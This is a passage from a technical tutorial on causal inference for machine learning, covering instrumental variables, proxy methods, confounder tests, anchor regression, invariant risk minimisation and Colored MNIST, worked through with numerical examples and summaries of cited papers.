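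Adjustment does not remove the bias from a feedback loop either. In the thermostat example the dial and the weather are independent, so there is no common cause to record. Adjusting for a recorded part of the weather that accounts for half of its variance moves the slope from −0.25 to 0. Adjusting for the dial instead moves it to −1, further from the true 0.5. Anything that warms or cools the room also changes the radiator through the thermostat, so adjustment would need a record of every influence on the temperature other than the radiator.

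### Instruments

An instrument is a variable that moves X, affects Y only through X and shares no cause with Y. Write Y = bX + ξ and take the covariance of both sides with an instrument Z:

Cov(Z, Y) = b · Cov(Z, X) + Cov(Z, ξ)

The last term is zero if Z is valid, so b = Cov(Z, Y)/Cov(Z, X). This holds however strong the confounder is, even if nobody has measured it.

The distance to the station did harm as a control, but it is what this method requires. Suppose distance is one of the reasons for walking included in N, so that N = Z + V, where Z is the distance, V is the other reasons, and each has variance ½. Then Cov(Z, X) = ½. Because Z has no link to C or M, Cov(Z, Y) is also ½, and the ratio is 1, the true effect.

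Two-stage least squares gives the same answer with two regressions and can use several instruments at once. The first stage predicts X from the instruments; here, that prediction is Z. The second stage regresses Y on the prediction instead of on X. The prediction contains none of the variation in walking that comes from health, so the slope is 1. Discarding that variation makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people, the standard error is about 0.1, twice that of the lottery, so matching the lottery's precision would take four times as many people.

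Now suppose that people who live further from the station also breathe cleaner air, so that one unit of distance adds p to walking and d directly to fitness. The ratio becomes (p + d)/p, which is too high by d/p. With d = 0.1 and p = 1, the error is a tolerable 0.1. With the same d and p = 0.1, the error is 1, as large as the bias of ordinary least squares. A weak instrument therefore magnifies the bias from a small direct effect, and collecting more data does not remove it. We also cannot estimate d from the data, because with a single instrument every value of d fits the same covariances for some value of b.

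Strictly valid instruments are rare, so researchers have tried to loosen the conditions. *Conditional Instrumental Variable Regression with Representation Learning for Causal Inference* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses instruments that become valid after adjustment for recorded covariates. For example, clinical guidelines may affect recovery only through their influence on treatment, once one compares patients of the same age, condition and inclination to seek help. Akbar and colleagues treat data augmentation as a relaxed kind of instrument. Instrumental estimates can also be hard to interpret. If walking benefits some people more than others, the estimate generally reflects the people whose walking depends on the distance, and they may not be typical.

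Instruments also work for reverse causation and feedback. If a lottery gives some patients a cooling blanket, it changes their fever but not their infection, so the ratio of its effect on infection to its effect on fever is 0, which is correct. In the thermostat loop, the dial record made the estimate worse when used as a control, but it works as an instrument. The dial moves the radiator by 0.67 and the room by 0.33, which gives the correct ratio of 0.5.

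Philip Wright's original application was a market, which is also a loop. A simple version is

Quantity = −Price + D
Price = Quantity + F

where D is buyers' income and F is frost, which raises growers' costs. Solving the two equations gives a price of (D + F)/2 and a quantity of (D − F)/2. If income has variance 3 and frost has variance 1, regressing quantity on price gives a slope of +0.5, an upward-sloping "law of demand" like Henry Moore's. With frost as the instrument the covariances are −½ and ½, and the ratio is −1, the true response of buyers. With income as the instrument the ratio is +1, which describes the sellers. Each instrument identifies the equation in which it does not appear, because it moves the price along that curve and leaves the curve where it is.

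### Instruments without straight lines

Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of an airline whose ticket prices and sales both surge in the holidays. The price of fuel can serve as an instrument, since it affects sales only through the ticket price. But there is no reason to expect the response to price to be a straight line. For a general causal function f, the instrument gives an equation instead of a ratio:

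E[Y | Z = z] = ∫ f(x) dP(x | z)

The left side is the average outcome at each value of the instrument. The right side is the average of f over the inputs that occur at that value. The average outcomes and the input distributions can be estimated from records, and the task is to find f.

Putting a neural network in each of the two stages fails to recover a nonlinear causal function. In the walking example, X is normal with mean z and variance 1.5 among people who live at distance z. If the causal function were x³, the average outcome at that distance would be z³ + 4.5z. A network that regresses Y on the predicted value of X would therefore learn x³ + 4.5x, because averaging X before cubing it gives a different result from averaging X³. DeepIV, a method from 2017, avoids this error by training one network to predict the whole distribution of X given the instrument, and then training a second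 network, f, so that its average over that distribution matches Y. Kernel methods work on the same principle but represent f as a weighted sum of fixed curves, which turns both stages into forms of ridge regression.

Solving the equation is hard even with a perfect instrument, because averaging smooths away the detail in f. If f contained a ripple sin(3x), with a height of 1 and a wavelength of about two units, the ripple in the average outcomes would be only about 0.001 high. To recover f, an estimator has to magnify that ripple nearly a thousandfold, which magnifies the sampling noise too. This makes the problem ill-posed. In practice the estimator must assume that f is fairly smooth, so it again needs regularisation, here to stabilise the solution.

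The input may also be too complicated to use directly, such as a free-text record of a patient's hospital treatment. Two-stage least squares needs at least as many instruments as inputs, so researchers often compress the record into a few numbers first. Lin, Lan and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression*, show how this can invalidate the instrument. Suppose a shortage of beds changes both the length of a patient's stay and the dose of a drug, and the compressed record keeps only the length of stay. The shortage then also affects recovery through the omitted dose, and this is the direct effect d again. In one of their simulations, the changes recommended by standard compression followed by two-stage least squares made outcomes worse. They instead regress the full treatment on the instruments first and keep the directions in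 which the instruments change it. They prove that, in a linear model with enough instruments, the changes recommended by this method improve the average outcome.

A deployed model can also be an instrument. Harris (2021), in *Strategic instrumental variable regression*, considers a university that announces how it will score applicants. Applicants work on whatever the rule rewards, so changing the rule changes their school grades and test scores. Harris assumes that the rule affects later college grades only through these. Family background confounds the grades and scores, but it cannot confound the rule if the university varies it at random. Small variations around a sensible rule are enough. Harris tested the idea on partly simulated data in which school grades had an effect of 0.5 on college grades and test scores had none. Least squares estimated that 100 extra test points raised college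 grades by about 0.05 grade points, regardless of sample size, while two-stage least squares converged to the true effects.

The method assumes that effects are linear and that applicants know the rule and respond to it rationally. Its weakest assumption is probably that the rule affects college performance only through grades and test scores. A student who works harder because of a new rule may pick up habits that help in college but appear in neither grades nor test scores, and the method would count the benefit of those habits as an effect of grades and scores.

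### Proxies for the confounder

Often a dataset lacks health itself but includes a rough measure of it, such as a doctor's rating, P = C + noise, where the noise has variance 1. Adjusting for this proxy removes only a third of the bias, because walking still carries information about health that the rating lacks. The best estimate of health from walking and the rating is (X + P)/3, so the best prediction of fitness is X + 2(X + P)/3, and the slope on walking is 5/3. Averaging more ratings with independent noise reduces the bias slowly. Eight ratings bring the slope to 1.2, and 18 bring it to 1.1.

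Two proxies are enough to recover the causal effect if one serves as an instrument for the other. Let P₁ be the doctor's rating and P₂ the person's own, each equal to C plus independent noise of variance 1. Replacing C by P₁ in the equation for fitness gives Y = X + 2P₁ plus an error, but that error contains the doctor's mistakes and is therefore correlated with P₁. P₂ can serve as an instrument for P₁ because it is correlated with health and independent of the doctor's mistakes. The first stage predicts P₁ from walking and P₂, which gives (X + P₂)/3. The second stage regresses fitness on walking and this prediction, and its coefficients are 1 and 2, the same as in the original equation.

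This depends on the mistakes being independent. If both ratings come from the same conversation and share half of their noise variance, the slope is 1.5. If they share all of it, the second rating adds no information and the slope is 5/3 again.

Proximal causal inference, which Miao and colleagues put on a general footing in 2018, extends the argument to curved effects and arbitrary distributions. It looks for a function h of the input and one proxy that satisfies

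E[Y | x, p₂] = E[h(P₁, x) | x, p₂]

for every x and p₂. Averaging h(P₁, x) over the whole population then gives E[Y | do(X = x)]. In the example, h is x + 2P₁ and its average is x. The two proxies have different roles. The person's own rating may influence how much they walk, but it must not affect fitness except through walking. The doctor's rating may influence fitness, but neither walking nor the person's own rating may affect it.

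The result also needs a condition called completeness. Roughly, every difference in the confounder must affect the proxies. A rating that distinguishes only "well" from "ill" cannot replace a confounder with three levels, because different mixtures of the three would produce the same ratings. Since nobody has recorded the confounder, researchers have to argue for completeness from knowledge of the subject. Like f in the instrument equation, h appears only inside an average, so the problem is ill-posed in the same way. Shao treats both problems as cases of one type of equation, and solves it with an adaptation of double machine learning that reduces the effect of first-stage errors.

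### Recovering hidden types

Proxies that fit the two roles can be hard to find. *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning* (Saha, Bates and Shah, 2026) drops the roles but assumes that the confounder has a finite number of values, so that the population consists of a few hidden types. The method needs three or more proxies that are independent of one another within each type.

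In a simple case, counting the unknowns shows why at least three proxies are needed. Suppose there are two types of people and each proxy is a yes-or-no question. Two questions have four combinations of answers, whose frequencies give three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns: the share of one type, and the probability of a yes to each question within each type. Three questions give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns, and except in degenerate cases the solution is unique, apart from the labelling of the two types.

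Saha and colleagues solve such equations by tensor decomposition, which breaks the joint distribution of the proxies into one component per type. They then compute the probability that each person belongs to each type, fit separate treatment and outcome models for each type, and average the effects over the population. In a dataset on smoking in pregnancy and birth weight, they found three types that matched socioeconomic classes.

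If health in the walking example is equally likely to be +1 or −1, two types describe it completely and the method recovers the slope of 1. No finite number of types fully describes normally distributed health. Even a perfect division into people of above-average and below-average health leaves a slope of about 1.53, because health still varies within each half. The analyst also usually has to specify the number of types, and the answers of one type must not look like a mixture of the other types' answers.

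Several simultaneous treatments can take the place of proxies. The "deconfounder" of Wang and Blei (2019) infers a substitute for the confounder from the pattern of treatments each person receives. Critics soon found cases in which that pattern does not determine the effect, but Saha and colleagues show that it does when there are at least three treatments, the confounder has finitely many values, and some further conditions hold.

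Repeated measurements can also help recover a causal effect. To estimate the effect of California's 1988 tobacco programme, researchers compared the state with a synthetic California, a weighted average of states without such a programme. They chose the weights so that smoking in the average closely followed smoking in California before 1988. Sood and Shah explain in *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* that this method accounts for hidden differences between states if a small number of stable factors produce them. A new influence that reached only California after 1988 would still look like an effect of the programme.

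### Testing for a hidden confounder

Every remedy needs some extra assumption or measurement, so it is useful to test whether a remedy is necessary. Schultheiss, Bühlmann and Yuan (2021), in *Higher-order least squares*, propose a test that fits the same linear model twice, the second time weighting each squared error by X². If the effect is linear and the noise is independent of X, both fits converge to the same slope. If they converge to different slopes, at least one of these assumptions is false.

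In the walking example, both slopes are 2 because all the variables are normal, so the test misses the confounder. If health is a coin flip and N remains normal, the second slope is 1.8, and the test will detect the difference in a large enough sample. If both are coin flips, the slopes agree again and the test misses the confounder. A difference between the slopes may come from a curved effect instead of confounding, and neither slope is necessarily close to the true effect.

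Chen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unobserved Confounders*, extend the test to curved effects by fitting kernel regressions instead of lines. In experiments with non-normal noise and 1,000 cases, their test raised no false alarms and detected more than 95% of the stronger confounders, while the linear test often reported confounding where there was only curvature. They also state a theorem that, given infinite data, the two fits coincide if and only if there is no hidden confounder, which is too strong in general. Weighting cases by the size of their inputs does not change the average outcome at any given input, so a fully flexible model converges to E[Y | X] with or without the weights, even if there is a confounder. The fits can differ only if the chosen family of curves is too narrow to contain E[Y | X]. The test therefore assumes that the family can represent the true effect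 but not the confounded one. This assumption fails in the walking example, where any family that includes straight lines can represent both.

In *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026) look for the confounder outside the data. They estimated the effect of mechanical ventilation in three large databases of intensive care patients, adjusting for age, sex, a severity score and physiological measurements. In all three, ventilation appeared to increase deaths among the patients who received it. Doctors would reject this conclusion, since they ventilate patients who are struggling to breathe. The researchers take the result as near-certain evidence that the records omit something the doctors saw.

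One way to find unrecorded confounders of a treatment decision is to ask the doctors who made it, because any confounder must have influenced them. Few doctors could list the unrecorded common causes of ventilation and death, but it is easier to compare two patients, one ventilated and one not, and explain why their treatment differed. The method selects pairs in which the ventilated patient looks no sicker in the records, so the explanation is likely to be something unrecorded. This works if hidden severity makes treatment more likely and if the hidden signs of severity tend to occur together. So far the method has been tested only on partly simulated data, with clinical notes standing in for the doctors' knowledge. A successful interview identifies a variable, such as visible difficulty in breathing, which the hospital must then start recording before anyone can adjust for it.

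## When a causal predictor withstands a change of environment

People who only want good predictions, and never plan to intervene, may still want the causal function. A model trained in one hospital may be used in another, where doctors order different tests and patients have different habits. Each setting, with its own data distribution, is called an environment. Moving to a new environment resembles an intervention, because something has changed how the inputs arise. Whether the causal function then predicts better than the ERM model depends on what has changed.

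### The worst case over all settings of the input

As before, let Y = f(X) + ξ, where ξ contains the hidden causes of Y. Suppose deployment may change how X arises but leaves f and the distribution of the hidden causes alone. Multiplying out the square gives the risk of any predictor h in the new environment:

E[(Y − h(X))²] = Var(ξ) + E[(f(X) − h(X))²] + 2E[ξ(f(X) − h(X))]

For h = f the last two terms vanish, so the causal function has a risk of Var(ξ) in every environment of this kind. If X is independent of the hidden causes in at least one possible environment, as it would be if a lottery assigned it, then the third term is zero there. The second term cannot be negative, so every other predictor has a risk of at least Var(ξ) in that environment. Therefore, no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than the causal function. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen,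 Pfister and colleagues, 2020) proves this result and calls an intervention that makes X independent of the hidden causes "confounding-removing".

In the walking example, the causal function has a risk of 5 whether people walk from habit, on doctor's orders or because of a lottery. If a lottery gives walking a variance of v, the ERM slope has a risk of 5 + v, which grows without limit as v increases.

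The strongest assumption is that f and the distribution of the hidden causes stay fixed. If the new population is in worse health, or if health matters more to fitness there, Var(ξ) changes and the proof no longer applies. The proof also uses squared loss and a residual added to f.

Predicting in a new environment also requires knowing f at the values of X that occur there. If the records cover walks of up to two hours and people in the new environment walk for six, the data do not determine f beyond two hours. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if the family of possible functions is flexible enough, generalising to such values requires a further assumption. Their method uses instruments to estimate f within the training range and assumes that f extends linearly outside that range.

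### Shifts that leave the confounding in place

Most changes are less drastic than a lottery. Suppose a city builds footpaths in some districts, chosen without regard to health, so that X = C + N + S, where S is an independent shift of variance t. Healthy people still walk more than others. Christiansen and colleagues call such an intervention confounding-preserving, because the hidden causes enter X exactly as they did before. Walking now has a variance of 2 + t and a covariance of 4 + t with fitness, so the best slope is

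(4 + t)/(2 + t).

This is 2, the ERM slope, when t = 0, and it approaches 1, the causal slope, as t grows. The table gives the risk of three slopes:

| Slope | t = 0 | t = 2 | t = 6 | t = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (ERM) | 3 | 5 | 9 | 23 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 5 | 8.5 |
| 1 (causal) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

ERM has lower risk than the causal function while the variance of the shift, t, is below 2. A slope of 1.5 has the lowest worst-case risk if t can take any value up to 2, but it does worse than the causal function once t exceeds 6. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that a predictor tuned to a set of interventions never has a higher worst-case risk than the causal function if the real interventions belong to that set, but it may if they do not.

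The best compromise is a slope of (4 + bt)/(2 + t), which depends on the true effect of walking, b. If b = 2, the slope stays at 2 however large the shift, and if b = 3, it rises towards 3 as the shift grows. We can't determine b from the records alone, so choosing a slope requires some evidence of what happens to Y when something shifts X.

### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, get this evidence from a recorded variable that nothing else in the system influences, such as the district or the year. They call it an anchor, A. Their method splits each prediction error into the part that A can predict and the rest, and chooses the coefficients that minimise

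average of (rest of the error)² + γ · average of (part of the error predicted by A)².

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. With γ = 0 it amounts to adjusting for A, and as γ grows it approaches two-stage least squares with A as the instrument.

Their first illustration uses the same equations as the walking example, except that X has one more cause, A, so that X = A + C + N, where A is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The method gives a slope of (4 + γ)/(2 + γ), the same formula as before with γ in place of t. With γ = 5, the slope is about 1.29, which has the lowest worst-case risk when the variance of future shifts in walking may be up to five times that of the shifts A produced in training.

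The test environment replaces A with a constant shift of 1.8. Adjusting for A then gives a risk of 6.24, two-stage least squares gives 5 and ordinary least squares gives 4.66. The best slope, about 1.38, gives a risk of 4.24. Anchor regression finds this slope when γ is 3.24, the square of the shift.

Unlike an instrument, an anchor may also affect Y directly or act on the hidden confounder. Suppose the districts differ in air quality, which affects walking and fitness only by improving health. One more unit of health raises walking by 1 and fitness by 3, so two-stage least squares gives a slope of 3, which is a badly wrong estimate of walking's effect. But if a new environment adds a shift of variance t to health, the risk is 5 + 4t for the causal slope, 3 + t for the ERM slope, and a constant 5 for the slope of 3. The robust predictor here is further from the causal function than the ERM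 model is.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues credit Martin Jakobsen with noticing that their estimators coincide with the k-class estimators, which economists have used since the 1950s to estimate causal effects. In *Causality and Generalizability* (2021), Jakobsen proves that k-class estimators in general protect predictions against limited interventions on outside variables.

### When the hidden cause acts differently

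The equation for Y can also change. Suppose Y = X + kC + M, where k was 2 in training but may differ in the new environment. The ERM slope then has a risk of (k − 1)² + 2, and the causal slope has a risk of k² + 1. If k rises to 3, the ERM slope has the lower risk, 6 compared with 10. If k falls to −2, perhaps because healthy people take a much harder course in a new version of the test, the ERM slope's risk is 11 and the causal slope's is 5.

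The two risks are equal at k = 1, and ERM is better for every larger k. The ERM model uses walking as a proxy for health, so it predicts better wherever good health still raises fitness by a reasonable amount. If k can take any value, every slope has an unbounded worst-case risk, and the minimax argument gives no reason to prefer the causal slope.

### Looking for relations that hold everywhere

Researchers often have data from several environments but do not know the causal graph. If the mechanism that produces Y is the same in every environment and all of Y's causes are recorded, the relation between those causes and Y will also be the same. Several methods reverse this reasoning by searching for a relation that holds in every environment and treating it as causal.

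*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses an example with the same structure as the earlier one about exposure, infection and fever. Suppose exposure and the other causes of severity each have variance 10 in one hospital and 20 in another, while the noise in the fever has variance 1 in both. Regressing severity on exposure alone gives a slope of 1 in both hospitals. Regressing it on exposure and fever together gives coefficients that change between hospitals, from 1/11 and 10/11 in the first to 1/21 and 20/21 in the second.

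Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, tests every subset of the inputs. A subset passes if the regression on it has the same coefficients and the same error distribution in all environments, and the method returns the inputs that all the passing subsets share. If the two hospitals differed only in the variance of exposure, exposure alone and exposure with fever would both pass, and the method would correctly return exposure. If there is no hidden confounder and the equation for Y is the same everywhere, the true set of causes should pass, so every input the method returns should be a cause.

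The method often returns no inputs. In the two hospitals above, it would reject exposure because the error variance is 10 in one and 20 in the other. It also needs a test for each subset of inputs, and 30 inputs have about a billion subsets.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) replaces the search over subsets with a training objective, so it can also handle inputs such as pixels. It looks for a representation of the data, Φ, on top of which the same final predictor w is optimal in every environment:

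minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must minimise Rₑ(v∘Φ) over all v in every environment e.

Rₑ is the risk in environment e. This is hard to optimise, because checking each candidate Φ requires solving another optimisation problem in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train a simpler version, IRMv1, in which Φ itself makes the prediction:

minimise Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (derivative of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²].

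The penalty measures whether multiplying all the predictions by some number would improve them. If the predictions are already optimal for an environment, rescaling them does not help, and the derivative is zero.

Only two linear predictors, exposure alone and the useless prediction of zero for everyone, have a derivative of zero in both hospitals. With a strong enough penalty, IRM should therefore choose exposure. Exposure alone has a risk of 10 in the first hospital and 20 in the second, whereas ERM on the pooled data has a risk below 1 in both. This loss of accuracy is worthwhile only if the link between infection and fever changes. In a hospital that gives every patient a drug that lowers fever by five units, for example, the ERM model's risk rises by about 22.

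Risk extrapolation, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalises differences in risk between environments. Its most common form, V-REx, adds the variance of the risks to the training loss. In the walking example, suppose the environments are the original city and one with a shift of variance 2. The causal slope has a risk of 5 in both cities, while every other slope's risk differs between them, so a strong penalty leads V-REx to the true effect despite the hidden confounder.

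IRM fails on the same data. The best slope is 2 in one city and 1.5 in the other, so the only predictor with a derivative of zero in both is again the useless one. The result is reversed in the two hospitals, where exposure alone has very different risks, so V-REx penalises it and favours the pooled ERM model, whose risks are almost equal. Each method assumes a particular kind of stability, and the user has to know which kind the data have.

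Bellot and van der Schaar (2020), in *Generalization and Invariances in the Presence of Unobserved Confounding*, explain that IRM has trouble with hidden confounders because they make the causal function's errors correlate with X, so the derivative at the causal function is not zero. But if the environments differ only in how X varies, that correlation has the same source everywhere, and the derivative is the same in each. Their method therefore penalises differences in the size of the derivative between environments. In the two cities, the covariance of walking and fitness rises from 4 to 6 and the variance of walking from 2 to 4, so the ratio of the increases is 1, the true effect. This treats the city as a kind of instrument that changes the variance of walking.

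The same approach can protect predictions against changes in hidden variables, provided such changes occurred in training. In one of the paper's simulations, the mean of a variable was 0 in one training environment and 1 in the other. The predictor's error then stayed stable as the mean rose to 5, whether the variable was a noise term behind the input, the hidden confounder or the outcome.

### Objections to invariant risk minimisation

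The theoretical guarantee for IRM covers only linear models and requires many environments. With d inputs and a representation of rank r, the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues needs about d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, or 100 environments for 100 inputs and a rank of 10. They tried to prove a similar theorem for nonlinear models but could not.

This many environments are needed because each one adds only one equation, derivative = 0, to constrain the coefficients. When there are fewer equations than coefficients, many predictors satisfy all of them, and minimising the training loss then selects the most accurate one. That predictor probably uses spurious features, which are inputs that predict the outcome in training without causing it and whose link to it can change.

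*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), by Rosenfeld and colleagues, turns this into a formal objection. In their linear model, if there are no more environments than spurious feature dimensions, some predictor that relies on the spurious features satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower risk than the invariant one. For nonlinear models, they construct a predictor that looks almost perfectly invariant in the training environments but behaves like the ERM model once the test environment is different enough, which is the situation IRM was meant to handle.

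A second objection is that the penalty only checks whether rescaling the predictions would improve them. Other changes might still improve them, so a derivative of zero does not prove that a predictor is optimal in each environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives simple problems, close to those that motivated IRM, in which IRMv1 accepts the wrong predictor and can generalise worse than ERM. Arjovsky and colleagues had already warned that the linear penalty can be zero for a predictor that is not invariant, though they expected the training loss to rule out most such predictors.

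The theorem describes the worst case. Arjovsky and colleagues found that two or three environments were often enough in practice, including in a test on coloured images of digits. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) offers a guarantee for nonlinear models, but only by assuming a particular family of distributions for the hidden factors behind the data. IRM can therefore work under favourable conditions, but these results do not refute the counterexamples, and a user with only a few environments generally can't tell whether the conditions hold.

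### Hidden causes and useful proxies

All these methods give up accuracy in exchange for stability, and if some causes of the outcome are hidden, they may not get the stability either. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, analyse a small model of this problem, which one can picture as a farm:

Yield = Rain + Irrigation + noise
Pond = Rain − Irrigation + noise

All the terms on the right are independent with variance 1. The farmer records irrigation and the pond's level, but not rain. Rain fills the pond and irrigation drains it. The pond has no effect on the yield, so a causal predictor would use irrigation alone, with a risk of 2. ERM also uses the pond's level as a proxy for rain, which lowers the risk to 1.5.

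On a farm where the average rainfall differs by δ, the irrigation-only model's risk rises to 2 + δ², while the ERM model's risk rises only to 1.5 + δ²/4. Irrigation is a cause of the yield, and the equation for the yield has not changed, but the relation between irrigation and yield differs between the farms because their average rainfall differs. No subset of the recorded inputs has a stable relation with the yield. If neighbours instead start pumping water in and out of the pond, its level becomes less informative, and the irrigation-only model has the lower risk when the variance of the pond's noise exceeds 3.

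The best inputs therefore depend on the environment. Zuo and Wang fit one predictor for each subset of the inputs, then use many training environments to learn which subset works best for each pattern of variances and correlations among the inputs. They can then choose a subset for a new environment without any outcome data from it.

Sometimes no rule based on the inputs alone can make this choice correctly. Suppose the variance of the rain rises by 10 on one farm, and pumping raises the variance of the pond's noise by 10 on another. Irrigation and pond level then have the same joint distribution on both farms, but the better model differs. On the first farm, the model with the pond has a risk of 4 and the model without it has a risk of 12. On the second, the model with the pond still has a risk of 4, but the model without it has a risk of 2.

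In simulations of the same model, Zuo and Wang also compared their method, which chooses among fixed predictors, with one that adjusts every coefficient to the environment. The more flexible method had a lower error when the training environments covered the shifts in the test, 1.81 against 2.11. After they added eight irrelevant inputs, its error rose to 3.02, against 2.15 for their method. On real data, choosing inputs with their method gave small improvements over fixed predictors.

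*Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) considers the harder case in which the mechanism that produces the outcome changes. Its method relies on an effect of the outcome whose own mechanism stays the same. Suppose that, at a given level of exposure, infected patients average 39°C and uninfected patients 37°C in every hospital. If patients with that exposure average 37.5°C in a new hospital, a quarter of them must be infected, even if the virus there is far less contagious than before. The method needs no diagnoses from the new hospital. Unlike IRM, which discards fever because its link to infection may change, it depends on that link staying the same, so it fails if the new hospital treats fevers differently.

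### Choosing among candidates with a few labelled cases

A hospital that adopts a model can usually check some of its own patients' outcomes. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) ask how much causal knowledge helps in that situation in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* They assume plenty of data from the old environment, n labelled cases from the new one, and a collection I of candidate subsets of the inputs that might have a stable relation with the outcome. They train one linear predictor per subset on the old data, and then have to use the labelled cases to identify which predictor is best in the new environment.

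In one example, an outcome has two causes and two symptoms, and every noise term has variance 1. In the new environment, the means of both causes shift by t. The mean of one symptom also shifts by t, in addition to the change due to the causes, while the mechanism of the other symptom stays the same. A model that uses all four inputs has a risk of 1/3 + t²/9. One that leaves out the shifted symptom has a risk of 1/2 for every t, and one that uses only the causes has a risk of 1. The full model is therefore the best of the three until t reaches about 1.2.

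In the same example, two training environments can be too few. If they differ only in the average level of one cause, the full model is optimal in both, so IRM and V-REx give the same predictor as ERM. Invariant causal prediction returns only the cause that differed. The risk of all these predictors grows without limit as t increases.

The main result of Kostin and colleagues concerns the margin Δ, the gap in target risk between the best candidate and the others. If a candidate has a low risk, their procedure can match it when Δ is at least of the order of

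log|I| / n,

where |I| is the number of candidates. The logarithm appears because a larger collection gives more opportunities for a bad candidate to look good by luck. With ten inputs and no causal knowledge there are 1,024 possible subsets, so the condition asks for about ten times as many labelled cases as with two candidates. Causal knowledge helps by making the collection smaller.

Picking the candidate with the lowest average error on the new cases may require a margin of order 1/√n. A margin of 0.01 would then need roughly 10,000 cases, compared with roughly 100 under the better condition, ignoring constants and the logarithm. The procedure first discards candidates whose predictions are far from those of a model trained only on the new cases. It then combines the remaining candidates, discards those whose predictions are far from the combination, and repeats. This works with smaller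 margins because two good predictors with similar risks also make similar predictions, so comparing them directly cancels much of the random error in their losses.

A lower bound also holds for two candidates. If n is below some constant divided by Δ, no algorithm can reliably get the benefit of the better one, even with unlimited data from the old environment. It is not known whether the logarithm is necessary for larger collections. The positive result also requires a minimum number of new cases, which grows slightly faster than the number of inputs, and requires that the inputs not vary much more in the new environment than in the old one.

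Causal knowledge therefore helps most when the environment has changed a lot. In the example, the margin between the full model and the one without the shifted symptom is 0.08 when t = 1.5 and 3.8 when t = 6, so at the larger shift the condition on the margin can be met with about one forty-sixth as many labelled cases. But the margin between the two stable models, with and without the unshifted symptom, is ½ for every value of t, so a larger shift does not make choosing between them easier.

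## Experiments in which the true effect is known

Researchers can measure a model's statistical risk on held-out records, but to measure its causal risk they need outcomes observed when someone sets the inputs, which ordinary records don't contain. They therefore often compare methods on data they simulate. Because they wrote the program that generates X and Y, they know the causal function f. They can also rerun the program with X set at random and measure each model's error under intervention directly.

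Some researchers simulate all the data. Others take real covariates, such as medical histories, and simulate only the treatment and the outcome. A few build a physical device, record its confounder and withhold it from the model.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built the best-known test of this kind in 2019, to try out IRM. It uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). The data arise in three steps:

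1. Label each image "low" or "high" according to the digit.
2. Flip the label with a probability of 25%.
3. Print the digit in one of two colours, which agrees with the label from step 2 in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test.

Nobody can predict the flips, so a model that uses only the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time. A model that uses only colour is right in 85% of training cases. When shape and colour disagree, colour is right about 65% of the time, so the most accurate rule in training is to follow the colour and ignore the shape. This rule is right in 10% of test cases.

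In the original 2019 results, ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A model trained by ERM on greyscale versions of the images reached 73.5% and 73.0%. IRM therefore came fairly close to the greyscale model, although its training did not specify that colour was the problem.

Colour is an effect of the label here, so predicting the label from it is a case of reverse causation. Akbar and colleagues describe the data as a loop, in which the image determines the label through the digit's shape, the label determines the colour, and the colour changes the image. Repainting a digit does not change its label. If we intervene on the image, the label "high" has probability 0.75 for a high digit and 0.25 for a low one, whatever the colour. Estimating this causal function is therefore enough to solve the task.

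ERM fails here because colour predicts the training labels more accurately than shape does. If colour had agreed with the label in only 70% of training cases, the most accurate rule would have followed shape whenever the two disagreed, and reversing the colours would not have reduced its accuracy.

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, replaced the images with one "shape" feature and one "colour" feature, and varied the correlation between colour and label. As agreement between colour and label in training rose from 50% to 98%, ERM's training accuracy rose towards 99%, but its accuracy on data with the correlation completely reversed fell to 14%. A model that used only shape stayed near 85% throughout.

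A second simulation in the same paper has a continuous outcome and a spurious feature whose sign flips in the test. ERM's squared error was about 18 times higher in the test than in training, and this ratio did not shrink with more data. An adjusted model's error rose by only 6%, but that model received the hidden variable behind the spurious feature, which ERM did not. The comparison therefore shows the value of recording that variable more than that of any training method.

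Chen, Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding*, made a version of the coloured-digit data in which a hidden variable influences both digit and colour. They trained several image generators on it and tested what colours would appear if someone chose the digit. Three conventional generators reproduced the confounded association. A generator designed for causal questions came closer to the truth and gave nearly the same answer each time it was trained from a new random start. This agreement was not evidence that the answer was right, because the observed data were compatible with a much wider range of answers. The paper's own method deliberately produces several generators that fit the data about equally well but disagree about the intervention, though it is not guaranteed to cover the whole range.

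### Training on some interventional data

If experiments are expensive, a designer might add a few experimental records to a large observational dataset and train on everything. In the walking example, suppose a fraction β of the records come from people whose walking was set by lottery. The covariance of walking and fitness is 4 in the ordinary records and 2 in the lottery records, and the variance of walking is 2 in both. ERM on the combined data therefore learns a slope of

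(4(1 − β) + 2β)/2 = 2 − β.

When 400 of the 40,000 records come from the lottery, the fitted slope is 1.99. Giving the two kinds of record equal total weight lowers it to 1.5. Fitting only the lottery records gives an unbiased estimate of the true slope, which is 1, with a standard error of about 0.08. Pooling fails because ERM treats the experimental records as if they came from the same distribution as the rest.

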